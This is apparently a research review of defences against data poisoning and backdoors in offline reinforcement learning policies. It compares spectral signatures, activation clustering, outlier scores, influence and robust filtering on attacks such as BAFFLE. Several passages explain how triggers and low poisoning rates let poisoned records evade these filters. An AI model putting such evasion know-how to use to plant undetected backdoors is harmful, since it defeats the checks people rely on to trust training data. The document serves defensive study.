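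They rate the detectors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compare faulty steps only with clean steps from the same times in the episode, because many scores drift upwards as an episode goes on. The AUROC of one detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories move apart, fell from 0.901 to 0.539 with this restriction.

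| Detector | What produces a high score | Mean AUROC | Clean steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Next state far from every prediction | 0.874 | 38% |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, slopes or variation over a window | 0.839 | 38% |
| Kernel density | Few clean records nearby | 0.730 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models predict different next states | 0.720 | 64% |
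| Autoencoder | Large reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean mean | 0.649 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar trajectories move apart | 0.539 | 74% |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations that keep adding up | 0.495 | 81% |

The two best detectors use information from more than one state. PEDM checks the effect of an action, and the time-series detector summarises a window of steps. The cumulative sum also combines evidence over time but did no better than chance on average, so combining steps does not help if the underlying score is weak.

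Results varied greatly by fault. Random sensor noise was almost trivial to detect, with an AUROC of 0.999 for the time-series detector. This fault most resembles the noise in ADG's tests, and detecting it is weak evidence that a method would detect a backdoor. Two other faults more closely resemble a careful attacker's edits. One replaced each observation with a genuine one from up to 10 steps earlier, so every state was realistic but in the wrong place, and the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.697. The other changed the spacecraft's movement only when it fired its main engine, and the best AUROC was 0.636. An attacker can also design a trigger to keep the outlier scores of poisoned data low.

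These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work for someone buying a dataset. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to clean trajectories, but a buyer may have only the suspect file. Their results also come from one policy in one simple environment. Even if PEDM's average performance carried over to a file in which 10% of steps were altered, a threshold that caught 95% of those steps would have a precision of about 22% and would delete more than a third of the clean data.

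Choosing the threshold from clean data alone can lead to the opposite error, late or missed alarms. PEDM's default threshold is the highest score on a held-out set of clean transitions, which keeps false alarms rare. With that threshold, PEDM took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, and it never raised one for the engine fault.

### Temporal-difference error and influence

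The scores so far ask whether a record is unusual, whereas a defender may care more about whether it affects the policy. Temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far a record disagrees with the learned estimate of future rewards:

TD error = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

Here Q is the learned Q-function, π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A large positive error means the step turned out better than the estimate, as it would if someone attached a false reward to a bad action.

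*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links the size of this error to how sensitive the learned model is to a change in the record. Records with large errors are therefore a sensible place to start a manual inspection. But a rare legitimate success also produces a large error, and a successful backdoor may leave a small one, because once Q has learned that the harmful action earns a high return when the trigger is present, the poisoned records match its estimates.

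Influence measures the effect of a record more directly. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define it as the change in a policy's estimated value when one transition is removed:

influence of record j = estimate without j − estimate with j

Retraining once for every record would be far too slow, so they derive exact formulas for several estimators. One of these estimates the value of a state-action pair by averaging over the N similar records nearby. Removing record j changes that average by

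(q − (r_j + γ q′_j)) / (N − 1)

where q is the current average, r_j is the record's reward and q′_j is the estimated value of what follows. The numerator is a TD error with its sign reversed. The full formula also adds up the knock-on effects on earlier states.

Suppose five neighbouring records average 10, and one of them is 30. Removing it changes the average by (10 − 30)/4, or −5. With 50 neighbours and the same average, the change would be only about −0.4. Influence is therefore more useful for finding isolated errors than repeated ones. In BAFFLE's hopper dataset, deleting one altered record would leave 199,999 other altered records, many of them similar.

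Gottesman and colleagues use influence to decide which records an expert should examine. They flag any transition that changes the estimated value by more than 5%. If there are none, the estimate appears stable, though it could still be wrong for other reasons. If a flagged transition leads to a state where the data contains nothing similar to the policy's next action, they conclude without consulting an expert that the data can't be used to evaluate the policy. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the action could plausibly have led to the recorded next state. If the expert rejects the transition, the analyst can remove it and recalculate, limit the conclusions to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or declare the estimate unreliable. When a chain of transitions is influential, showing the expert one of them is often enough.

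An intensive care doctor helped test the method on records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. It flagged six of the 6,863 transitions in the evaluation data, which covered 346 patient trajectories. One flagged transition showed a sudden, untreated fall in blood pressure and changed the estimated value by 29%. The patient was alert and the surrounding readings were normal, so the doctor judged the low reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, a patient deteriorated but treatment appeared to start one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the data were corrected, these two transitions were no longer influential.

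Reviewing six records instead of thousands is practical, and the procedure found real problems. Backdoors are harder to detect this way because the value estimate measures ordinary performance, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Poisoned records may therefore have little influence on the estimate even if they completely determine what the policy does when the trigger appears. A defender could instead measure influence on the estimated value of triggered states, but would first have to work out what the trigger is.

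## Spectral signatures and activation clustering, and how they are adapted to policies

A trigger can only make a backdoored policy switch to the harmful action by changing the policy's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers produce for each record. Defenders can use spectral signatures and activation clustering to search for that change. Researchers designed both for classifiers, and some of the methods' assumptions fail for a policy with continuous actions.

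### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied networks that classify small photographs. The attacker added a mark, sometimes a single pixel, to images of one class and labeled them as another. The "bird" class might then contain real birds and marked planes. The two groups overlap too much to separate by raw pixels. But training strengthens the features that help predict the label, and the mark predicts it almost perfectly, so the groups' activations move apart in the network's later layers.

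The filter has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label and collect their activations R(x) from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activation R̄ from each.
4. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared projection onto v:

   score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

6. Remove the highest scores. If at most a fraction ε of the records are poisoned, remove 1.5ε.

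After repeating steps 2 to 6 for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

When Tran and colleagues added marked images of cars to the "cat" class, the poison created a new dominant direction. The largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. When they added 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000, the filter usually removed all or nearly all of them.

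### When the top direction finds the poison

The method needs the poisoned group to be far enough from the clean group to determine the top direction. If d is the distance between their average activations, the variance along the line joining the averages is

ordinary variance + ε(1 − ε)d²

The second term has to outweigh the clean data's own variation. Tran and colleagues show that the filter can separate the groups if

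d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Some cutoff then exists that fewer than a fraction ε of clean records exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of poisoned records fall below.

The 6 is not a sharp boundary. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise it, and their finite-sample version uses 10. Reworking their argument for a 10% poisoning rate gives about 7.4.

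The required distance grows as the poisoning rate falls. With the constant of 6, it is 7.7σ at a 10% poisoning rate and 24.5σ at 1%. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code still succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, found that attacks with lower poisoning rates evaded the spectral filter.

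A network with two hidden units shows how the filter can fail. Suppose the first unit follows the robot's stride and has a variance of 4, while the second responds to the trigger and has a variance of 1 apart from that response. Poisoning 10% of the records shifts those records' average on the second unit by d and changes nothing else. Since σ² is 4, the condition requires d² to be at least 240.

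| d | Condition met? | Variance, stride unit | Variance, trigger unit | Average clean score | Average poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 4 | 37 | 5 | 325 |
| 6 | No | 4 | 4.24 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 5 | No | 4 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |

At a distance of 20, the filter works easily. At 5, it selects the stride direction, and poisoned records score no higher than clean ones, even though they lie five standard deviations from the clean average on the trigger unit. In the middle row, the filter narrowly succeeds without meeting the condition. Halving the poisoning rate to 5% would reduce the trigger unit's variance in that row to 2.7, and the filter would fail.

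Real attacks can produce this kind of failure. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that a network barely separates from the clean images of their class. The test used 100 of them among 800 images, with the filter set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, the filter found no poisoned images, even though the defender already knew which class contained them.

### Activation clustering

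Activation clustering assigns each record to one of two groups instead of scoring it along one direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network gives a clean and a poisoned record the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's own features, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

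Activation clustering collects activations from the last hidden layer and separates them by label. Within each label, it reduces each record's activations to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, which finds directions that vary independently of each other. Six or 14 numbers worked about equally well. It then splits the records with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

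On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this procedure separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave an average F1 of 0.16.

K-means with k = 2 splits even clean data into two clusters, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to decide this.

**Cluster size.** If 10% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should contain about 10% of the class's records. Clean classes usually split more evenly, but the most uneven split was 70/30. Later researchers often flag any cluster with less than 35% of the records, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023). That rule would have deleted 30% of the records in a clean class that split 70/30.

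**Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each record, let a be its average distance to the other records in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A record with a = 2 and b = 6 has a silhouette of 0.67. One with a = 4 and b = 5 has a silhouette of 0.2, and one that lies closer to the other cluster than to its own has a negative silhouette. The score for the split is the average silhouette over all records. Calculating it exactly for two million records would require about two trillion distances, so a defender would have to use a sample.

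Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Their clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and their poisoned classes 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly. The overlap was much worse in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where many clean sets of images scored higher than sets containing backdoor samples.

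In reclassification, the defender trains another network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the records in that cluster. The cluster is probably clean if most records get their recorded label, and probably poisoned if most get some other label. Chen and colleagues found this the most reliable test.

A similar test for policies would compare a cluster's recorded actions with those of a policy trained without that cluster. Large disagreements would be suspicious, but a cluster of rare, skilled actions could produce them too. The test would also require another training run.

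### Policies have no class labels

Analyzing one class at a time removes the large differences between classes, which would otherwise dominate the activations. A walking robot's action, however, is a list of torques with no obvious division into classes.

Both filters have worked on mixed classes, Tran and colleagues' on a "pets" class of cats and dogs, and Chen and colleagues' on a class that merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because the network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8 once they shared a label. A policy, however, has to distinguish a foot about to land from a foot that has just left the ground, because they need different torques. Clean records may therefore be spread widely in its last hidden layer, and skilled and clumsy behaviour may form separate clusters.

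Published tests on reinforcement learning policies have grouped records in different ways:

- Gong and colleagues describe no grouping by action in their tests of both filters on BAFFLE.
- Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, studied a controller that sets a car's acceleration. They divided 80,000 clean and 800 triggered samples into acceleration and deceleration sets before applying the spectral method.
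- *BLAST* (2025) tests a combat game with separate action types, so the grouping is easy. It has six sets, five for movement and one for attack.

Dividing by sign is reasonable for one action dimension, but the number of groups grows quickly with more. Splitting each torque in two gives eight groups for the hopper, which has three torques, and 64 for half-cheetah or walker2d, which have six. Splitting each torque in three gives 27 groups for the hopper and 729 for the other two.

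Grouping can also make poisoned records the majority within a group. BAFFLE's hopper file has 1.8 million clean records and 200,000 altered ones. If the clean records were split evenly among eight groups and all the altered ones fell into a single group, that group would contain 225,000 clean records and 200,000 poisoned ones (47%). If clean records used those actions less often than average, most of the group could be poisoned. The group's average would then lie closer to the poisoned records, so the clean records would score higher and the filter would delete them first. A defender should therefore compare results with and without grouping, and inspect any group that the two approaches treat very differently.

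Continuous actions are a problem for other defences too. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) detects backdoors in a running policy by monitoring shifts in its action distribution, but leaves continuous actions to future work.

### Actor or critic, and which layer

Many offline algorithms train an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which learns the Q-function. Behavioural cloning has only an actor.

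The actor takes only the state as input. Two records with the same state therefore have identical activations, even if one has a harmful action and a false reward, so a filter based on these activations can only detect triggered states. Still, the actor seems the better place to look for a backdoor, because it has to produce a different action when the trigger appears and its later layers must carry the information needed to do that.

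The critic's input includes the action, so its activations reflect more of the record. But its output is a single number, and BAFFLE's false rewards give the harmful actions a fairly high value. By the last hidden layer, poisoned records may therefore look much like successful clean ones, though an earlier layer might preserve the difference. The published tests on policies do not establish which of the two networks is better, so comparing them would be useful.

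Good evidence supports using late layers in classifiers. Tran and colleagues succeeded with many late layers and reported results for the one that removed the most poison on average. Chen and colleagues got better results on digits from the last hidden layer alone than from all the layers together. Policies for simulated robots are often much smaller than image classifiers. Wang and colleagues' controller had only two hidden layers to choose from, each with 256 units.

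A policy's last hidden layer feeds directly into the torques, so the largest variations in its activations probably follow the robot's movements. Gong and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to its components along the three directions of greatest variance. If the trigger's direction ranked fourth, this step would discard it before clustering.

### Training twice

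The activations come from a scoring model, so a defender who wants to filter before training the final policy must train twice. A second full run would roughly double the training compute. The spectral calculation adds little to that. Activations from a 256-unit layer for two million records take up about 2 GB, and a single pass through them is enough to calculate their 256 × 256 covariance matrix.

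The scoring model can use less compute, but it has to learn the backdoor. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a network trained with 250 poisoned images misclassified only 74% of triggered images, and the filter left 57 of the 250 in the data. With 500 poisoned images, the network misclassified 90%, and only seven poisoned images remained after filtering. Stopping training early to save time could therefore weaken the filter.

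Behavioural cloning is a natural candidate for the scoring model because, like a classifier, it learns directly from recorded examples, and it does not depend on value estimates that might fail to converge. A policy that has barely learned its task is a poor choice because its activations may contain little information about either normal behaviour or the trigger.

The defender can also use the scoring model to check a suspicious group of states, by replaying them in a simulator to see whether they make the policy behave badly. This check isn't possible with an outlier score computed only from the data.

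### Guessing the poisoning rate

The spectral method removes a fixed number of records, even from a clean file. The defender sets that number, usually at 1.5ε, on the assumption that ε is close to the true poisoning rate. In their tests on BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues set it at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, which a real defender would not know. At a 10% poisoning rate in the hopper file, this means removing 240,000 records, at least 40,000 of them clean.

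A real defender who guessed the poisoning rate wrongly could do much worse. If they guessed 2%, they would remove 60,000 records and catch at most 30% of the poisoned ones. If they guessed 20%, they would remove 600,000 records, including at least 400,000 clean ones, or 22% of the clean data.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models trained across several data owners, avoids the fixed quota by flagging scores significantly above the mean, but this still requires a threshold. Squared scores have a long tail, and if clean projections are normally distributed, about 8% of clean records will score more than three times the clean mean. Activation clustering needs no estimate of ε to split the data, but judging clusters by size requires a similar assumption about how much of the data could be poisoned.

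### Refinements from robust statistics

One way to avoid relying on a single wrong direction is to use several. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies the spectral method with one to five singular vectors. In the two-unit example above with d = 5, adding the squared projections onto both directions gives clean records an average score of 5.25 and poisoned records an average of 25.25. In a layer with 256 units, each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to the score, so using all of them could make the poisoned records hard to detect again.

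*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) makes the choice less abrupt. It replaces the single vector with a matrix U that gives weight to many directions at once:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ)

where μ is the mean. A parameter controls how strongly U favours the directions with the most variance. At one extreme, it uses only the top direction, and at the other it weights all directions equally. This helps when outliers differ from the clean data in several ways, as they might if an attacker planted several triggers.

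Another approach, called whitening, rescales the activations so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. SPECTRE (2021) does this using a covariance estimate that limits the influence of outliers. In the d = 5 example, dividing each unit by its clean standard deviation reduces the stride unit's variance from 4 to 1 and leaves the trigger unit's at 3.25, so the top direction now points to the poison.

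The robust estimate is essential because dividing by the standard deviation of the whole file, poison included, gives both units a variance of exactly 1 and leaves no top direction to find. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that filtering can fail without whitening, and also when whitening uses a non-robust estimate. In its example, the poison lies near the centre of the clean data after projection, so removing the most extreme points increases the share of poison in the remaining data.

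As with Mahalanobis distance, a robust estimate can also make rare expert behaviour in a mixed-quality dataset stand out along with the poison.

### Filtered policy gradient

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies spectral scoring within reinforcement learning. In its online setting, an attacker can change the rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of episodes. At each update, the basic algorithm fits a linear model to estimates of future return and uses the model's weights to improve the policy. Filtered policy gradient replaces the ordinary fit with one based on *Sever* (2018), a method for filtering data during training.

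The filter scores gradients instead of activations. For a record with features x and estimated return y, the gradient of the squared error under weights w is

gradient = −2(y − w · x)x

This measures how strongly the record pulls on the fit. The procedure is:

1. Fit the model to all the records currently kept.
2. Centre their gradients, find the top singular vector and square each projection.
3. If the average score is below a preset limit, stop.
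4. Otherwise, draw a cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, remove the records that reach it, and return to step 1.

A record with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal in that round. The procedure stops when the remaining variation is small enough, so the defender has to choose the limit on variation but does not need to know ε.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible return grows no faster than ε^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, even if the false rewards are unlimited in size. The proof assumes, among other things, a linear value function and initial states that cover the environment well. Halving this bound requires reducing ε by a factor of 16. If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the basic algorithm without a filter achieves a bound proportional to √ε. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with a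 discount of γ, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ε/(2(1 − γ)), however much data it has.

They tested a neural-network version on six simulated robot tasks. The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing their rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. The unfiltered algorithm failed completely in every task, while the filtered version performed about as well as it did without an attack. With a multiplier of 100, the half-cheetah robot trained without the filter learned to run backwards. The filter caught more of the corrupted data as the multiplier grew, which makes sense because exaggerated rewards produce exaggerated gradients.

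BAFFLE's edits are much harder to find this way. Its rewards are ordinary, and once a network has learned the backdoor, prediction errors shrink and gradients shrink with them, so this filter has the same weakness as temporal-difference error. The guarantee also covers only average return, not the policy's behavior when the trigger appears.

Storage is also a problem for large offline datasets. A hopper policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 parameters, so storing one gradient for each of two million records would take roughly 560 GB, compared with 2 GB for the activations. Zhang and colleagues say the memory and time needed for this calculation make their method hard to use with large networks.

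## How the activation-based filters performed in tests

Gong and colleagues published the most detailed test of spectral signatures and activation clustering on offline reinforcement learning, trying both filters on policies they had backdoored with BAFFLE. On average, the filters did little better than random deletion in two of the four tasks. But a few individual results were excellent, and one of them was perfect.

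For each task, Gong and colleagues trained policies with nine algorithms on the poisoned file. They fed each policy a mixture of triggered and normal observations and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer. For activation clustering, they reduced each record's activations to three numbers, split the records into two clusters and flagged any cluster that held less than 35% of the records. The spectral filter removed a number of records equal to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned ones. Results are averages of five repeats, but Gong and colleagues appear to have trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so the repeats may not capture how much the results vary between training runs.

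### Comparing the averages with chance

Gong and colleagues do not give the share of triggered observations in the mixture. It is probably 10%, the poisoning rate of the training files, because four of the clustering precisions are exactly 10.0%, as they would be at that share if the clusters were unrelated to the trigger.

At that rate, a spectral filter that picked records at random would flag 12% of them, with a precision of 10%, a recall of 12% and an F1 of 0.11. A perfect one would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 83%, because it would have to remove some clean records to fill its budget. For clustering, a random cluster has a precision of 10% and a recall equal to its share of the records, so its F1 can't exceed 0.16 if it holds less than 35% of them.

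| Task | Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Clustering | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 |
| Hopper | Spectral | 9.3% | 10.6% | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | Clustering | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | Spectral | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.08 |
| Walker2d | Clustering | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 |
| Walker2d | Spectral | 19.0% | 30.5% | 0.22 |
| Driving | Clustering | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 |

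Gong and colleagues also report an average F1 of 0.34 across the two filters for driving, which implies an F1 of about 0.26 for the spectral filter.

In the hopper and half-cheetah tasks, the activation-based filters did about as well as deleting records at random. They did better on Walker2d, but still missed about two-thirds of the poisoned records.

### What the averages hide

The next table gives the F1 for each algorithm, with C for clustering and S for the spectral filter. TD3+BC learns a value function and also trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. The other unfamiliar names are also offline algorithms, and most of them keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

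| Algorithm | Hopper C | Half-cheetah C | Walker2d C | Driving C | Hopper S | Half-cheetah S | Walker2d S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BCQ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.42 |
| BEAR | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CQL | 0.21 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.35 |
| IQL | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
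| PLAS-P | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| SAC-off | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| TD3+BC | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Clustering either worked well or hardly at all. Six of its 36 scores are above 0.5, and the other 30 are no higher than 0.23. The average on the driving task was 0.42, but four algorithms scored at least 0.68 and the other five at most 0.12. Gong and colleagues conclude that activation clustering cannot detect their attack effectively. That conclusion is too strong for a task in which clustering on a CQL policy found every poisoned record and flagged no clean ones.

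A clustering score of zero could mean that neither cluster was small enough to flag, or that the flagged cluster held only clean records. The second outcome is worse because deleting clean records raises the share of poison in the remaining data. The spectral filter always removes its full quota, so when it scores zero, it has removed only clean records. This happened in nine of the 27 robot results. Applied to the whole hopper file, the filter would have deleted 240,000 clean records and raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 11.4%. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 24,000 poisoned records. The filter does this badly only if the poisoned records lie unusually close to the centre along the direction it examines, which is plausible for a trigger made of median velocities.

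F1 is also a questionable way to rank the two best Walker2d results, because many buyers would prefer the IQL result despite its lower F1. With CQL, clustering had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 70%. On the full file of a million records, it would delete only about 900 clean records but leave 30,000 poisoned ones. With IQL, precision was 36% and recall was 100%, so clustering would delete about 178,000 clean records and leave no poisoned ones.

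*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* recommends a different measure, the share of unflagged records that are clean. In its tests on models of program code, this share tracked the attack's success after filtering more closely than recall did. By that measure, IQL scores 100% and CQL about 97%.

The remaining 3% could still harm a trained policy. Gong and colleagues did not test poisoning rates that low, but Zhao and colleagues poisoned a randomly chosen 5% of a Walker2d file, using a different trigger and different harmful actions. In their test, a 20-step trigger reduced the return of a CQL policy from 3,485 to 1,803.

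### Some figures do not fit the stated method

The spectral filter removes 1.2 records for every poisoned one, so its recall should be 1.2 times its precision. Most of the results roughly match this ratio. On Walker2d, however, the filter has a precision of 24.5% and a recall of 62.0% for CQL, and a precision of 9.6% and a recall of 50.2% for PLAS-P. Either the filter removed far more records than its budget allowed in these two cases, or the printed figures are wrong.

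Some of the clustering figures have a similar problem. If 10% of the observations were poisoned and every flagged cluster held less than 35% of all observations, recall could be at most 3.5 times precision. Four results exceed this limit. The most extreme is behavioural cloning on Walker2d, where a precision of 10.0% and a recall of 78.9% imply that the flagged cluster held 79% of the observations. The results would fit the 35% rule if only about 4% of the observations were poisoned, but then the four precisions of exactly 10.0% would be a strange coincidence. More likely, Gong and colleagues did not apply the rule in every run.

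The strongest clustering results fit the method, and the discrepancies mostly affect results that were already poor. The discrepancies are still a good reason not to give much weight to small differences in the table.

The experiment also did not test the procedure on unpoisoned files, so we don't know how often it would wrongly flag an honest supplier's data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, includes clean controls because a 35% limit does not prevent all false alarms.

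### Why the results differ so much

Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving trigger is easier to detect because a white patch differs sharply from the surrounding pixels. *CatBack*, the study of tabular data, found a similar pattern. Spectral signatures could detect the more obvious triggers from earlier attacks but failed to detect or remove the study's own poisoned records in more than 75% of cases.

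The patch can't be the whole explanation, since clustering scored zero on the driving task with AWAC, BCQ and BEAR. Detection is also possible with sensor readings. Walker2d and half-cheetah both have 17 sensor values, six torques and a million records, and Gong and colleagues built their triggers in the same way, but clustering with CQL scored 0.82 on one and 0 on the other.

A policy's activations were sometimes useful even when it had not learned its task well. On the driving task, the three algorithms that drove well (BC, CQL and IQL) all gave good clusters, but TD3+BC scored 0.92 with a policy that could barely drive, earning a return of 49 compared with 420 for IQL. On the hopper task, the best spectral score came from SAC-off, whose policy had hardly learned to hop.

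The strength of the backdoor doesn't predict detection either. A 20-step trigger reduced the IQL driving policy's performance by only 9.1%, yet clustering scored 0.94. A trigger of the same length reduced the performance of the hopper's behavioural cloning policy by 86.4%, and clustering scored 0.06. Evidently, a patch can change a network's activations strongly with little effect on its actions. It can also change the actions completely when the shift in activations is small compared with their ordinary variation during a stride.

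The training algorithm clearly affects how well the filters work, but the experiment does not show why. The reason may be that some algorithms divide the work between networks. BCQ, for example, uses a separate model to generate actions like the recorded ones, and the trigger may have much of its effect in that model, outside the layer that Gong and colleagues examined. Comparing layers and networks within the same policy would test this.

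The performance of BIRD, a detector that looks for patterns that cause unusually large drops in reward, also varied with the training algorithm. *BLAST*, the study of backdoors in a combat game, tested BIRD on nine combinations of map and training algorithm. BIRD detected the backdoor in only two of them, which were on different maps and used different algorithms.

### Choosing a scoring model without knowing the answer

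CQL and IQL have the highest average clustering scores over the four tasks, at 0.51 and 0.46, and no other algorithm exceeds 0.25. Either would be a reasonable starting point for a defender, but this choice selects the algorithms after seeing their results on just four tasks, and clustering with CQL detected no poisoned trajectories in the half-cheetah file.

Results on code models are also discouraging. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), activation clustering's results varied with both the model and the clustering settings, and the method flagged many records even in clean datasets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* found that other settings worked better than the commonly used ones in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios.

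A defender could train several models instead of choosing one in advance, then check whether they flag the same records. This would probably have worked on Walker2d. The IQL policy's cluster held about 28% of the file, including all the poison. The CQL cluster held about 7% of the file and was almost entirely poison, so nearly all of it must lie inside the IQL cluster. If the two clusters were unrelated, only about 28% of the CQL cluster would lie there.

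Two policies might also single out the same unusual but unpoisoned records, such as falls, so agreement doesn't prove poisoning. The defender would have to inspect the flagged records. In the driving data, a person could see the white patch in every flagged image. In the Walker2d data, a program could check whether the flagged states share the same three velocities. This approach requires an extra training run for each model, and there appears to be no published test of it on offline reinforcement learning data.

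On the other two tasks, even a defender who knew the best combination of algorithm and filter would have reached an F1 of only 0.33 for the hopper and 0.29 for half-cheetah.

### The traffic-control study

Wang and colleagues had already tried both filters on a policy that uses sensor values. The policy drives one car on a circular road with 20 others and is meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The triggers are particular combinations of the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. One trigger made the controlled car brake and cause congestion, and another made it accelerate into the car ahead.

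The triggers were chosen partly to avoid detection. For example, the typical congestion trigger had a Mahalanobis distance of 15.48 from the genuine data, while 99% of genuine samples fell within 26.98. The controller was then retrained on a mixture of genuine and triggered samples. The backdoor caused a crash in all 20 simulated tests of the collision attack.

The detection test used 80,000 genuine samples and 800 triggered ones, about 1% of the total. For both attacks, the spectral scores of the triggered samples fell within the range of the genuine ones. Activation clustering did not separate them either, and the silhouette scores were almost the same, at 0.74 for genuine data and 0.75 for poisoned data.

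The silhouette comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because 99% of the samples in the poisoned set are genuine. If the two clusters stay where they are, adding 800 triggered samples can raise an average of 0.74 by less than 0.003, however well those samples fit. The score could change noticeably only if k-means moved its clusters to isolate the triggered samples, which is unlikely for so small a group. The clusters also mixed triggered and genuine samples, which is a more useful finding.

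The genuine score also shows that a high silhouette score doesn't prove poisoning. Chen and colleagues note that a defender should ideally use trusted clean data to learn what score to expect. Wang and colleagues had such data, but it didn't reveal the attack.

An earlier study, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti et al., 2019), tried activation clustering on a backdoored game-playing policy without success, and also suggested that the cause was the small share of poisoned training data. That may well be right for its attack, but it can't explain the failures against BAFFLE, which poisons 10% of the dataset.

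### The reviewers' concern and later tests

The reviewers who accepted the BAFFLE paper noted, among other concerns, that it lacked tests against state-of-the-art defences. In response, Gong and colleagues tested a defence by Bharti and colleagues, which tries to remove triggers from observations while the policy is running. The defence recovered only about 16% of the return that the hopper policies had lost to the trigger. It does not filter the training data, so the test did not show whether a better filter could find the poisoned records.

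No one appears to have published a replication of the filtering experiment. Zhao and colleagues re-ran the BAFFLE attack with CQL, IQL and BCQ, but measured only the damage it caused. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a new attack using BAFFLE's record format and listed the lack of a targeted defence as a limitation of their work.

The closest later test is in *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used Decision Transformers. Its attacker modifies a trained model instead of poisoning the original training data. Clustering that followed BAFFLE's procedure had a precision and recall of 0%. A spectral detector caught almost no triggered inputs in the hopper and Walker2d tasks at any of five thresholds. On half-cheetah, it caught every triggered input at a threshold of 2.0, with 3% false alarms, and none at 2.5. A defender could easily miss such a narrow range of thresholds.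 All these results come from one random seed and one target action.

Dai and colleagues argue that clustering fails because the model processes states, actions and returns-to-go in the same sequence. These types of input differ from each other much more than a triggered state differs from a clean one, so the differences between types dominate the activations. If so, a defender could try clustering only the activations that belong to states, but Dai and colleagues do not report doing this. Their supporting plot compares a clean model with a backdoored one on clean trajectories. It shows that the two models are hard to tell apart without the trigger, which is a different problem from separating triggered records from clean ones.

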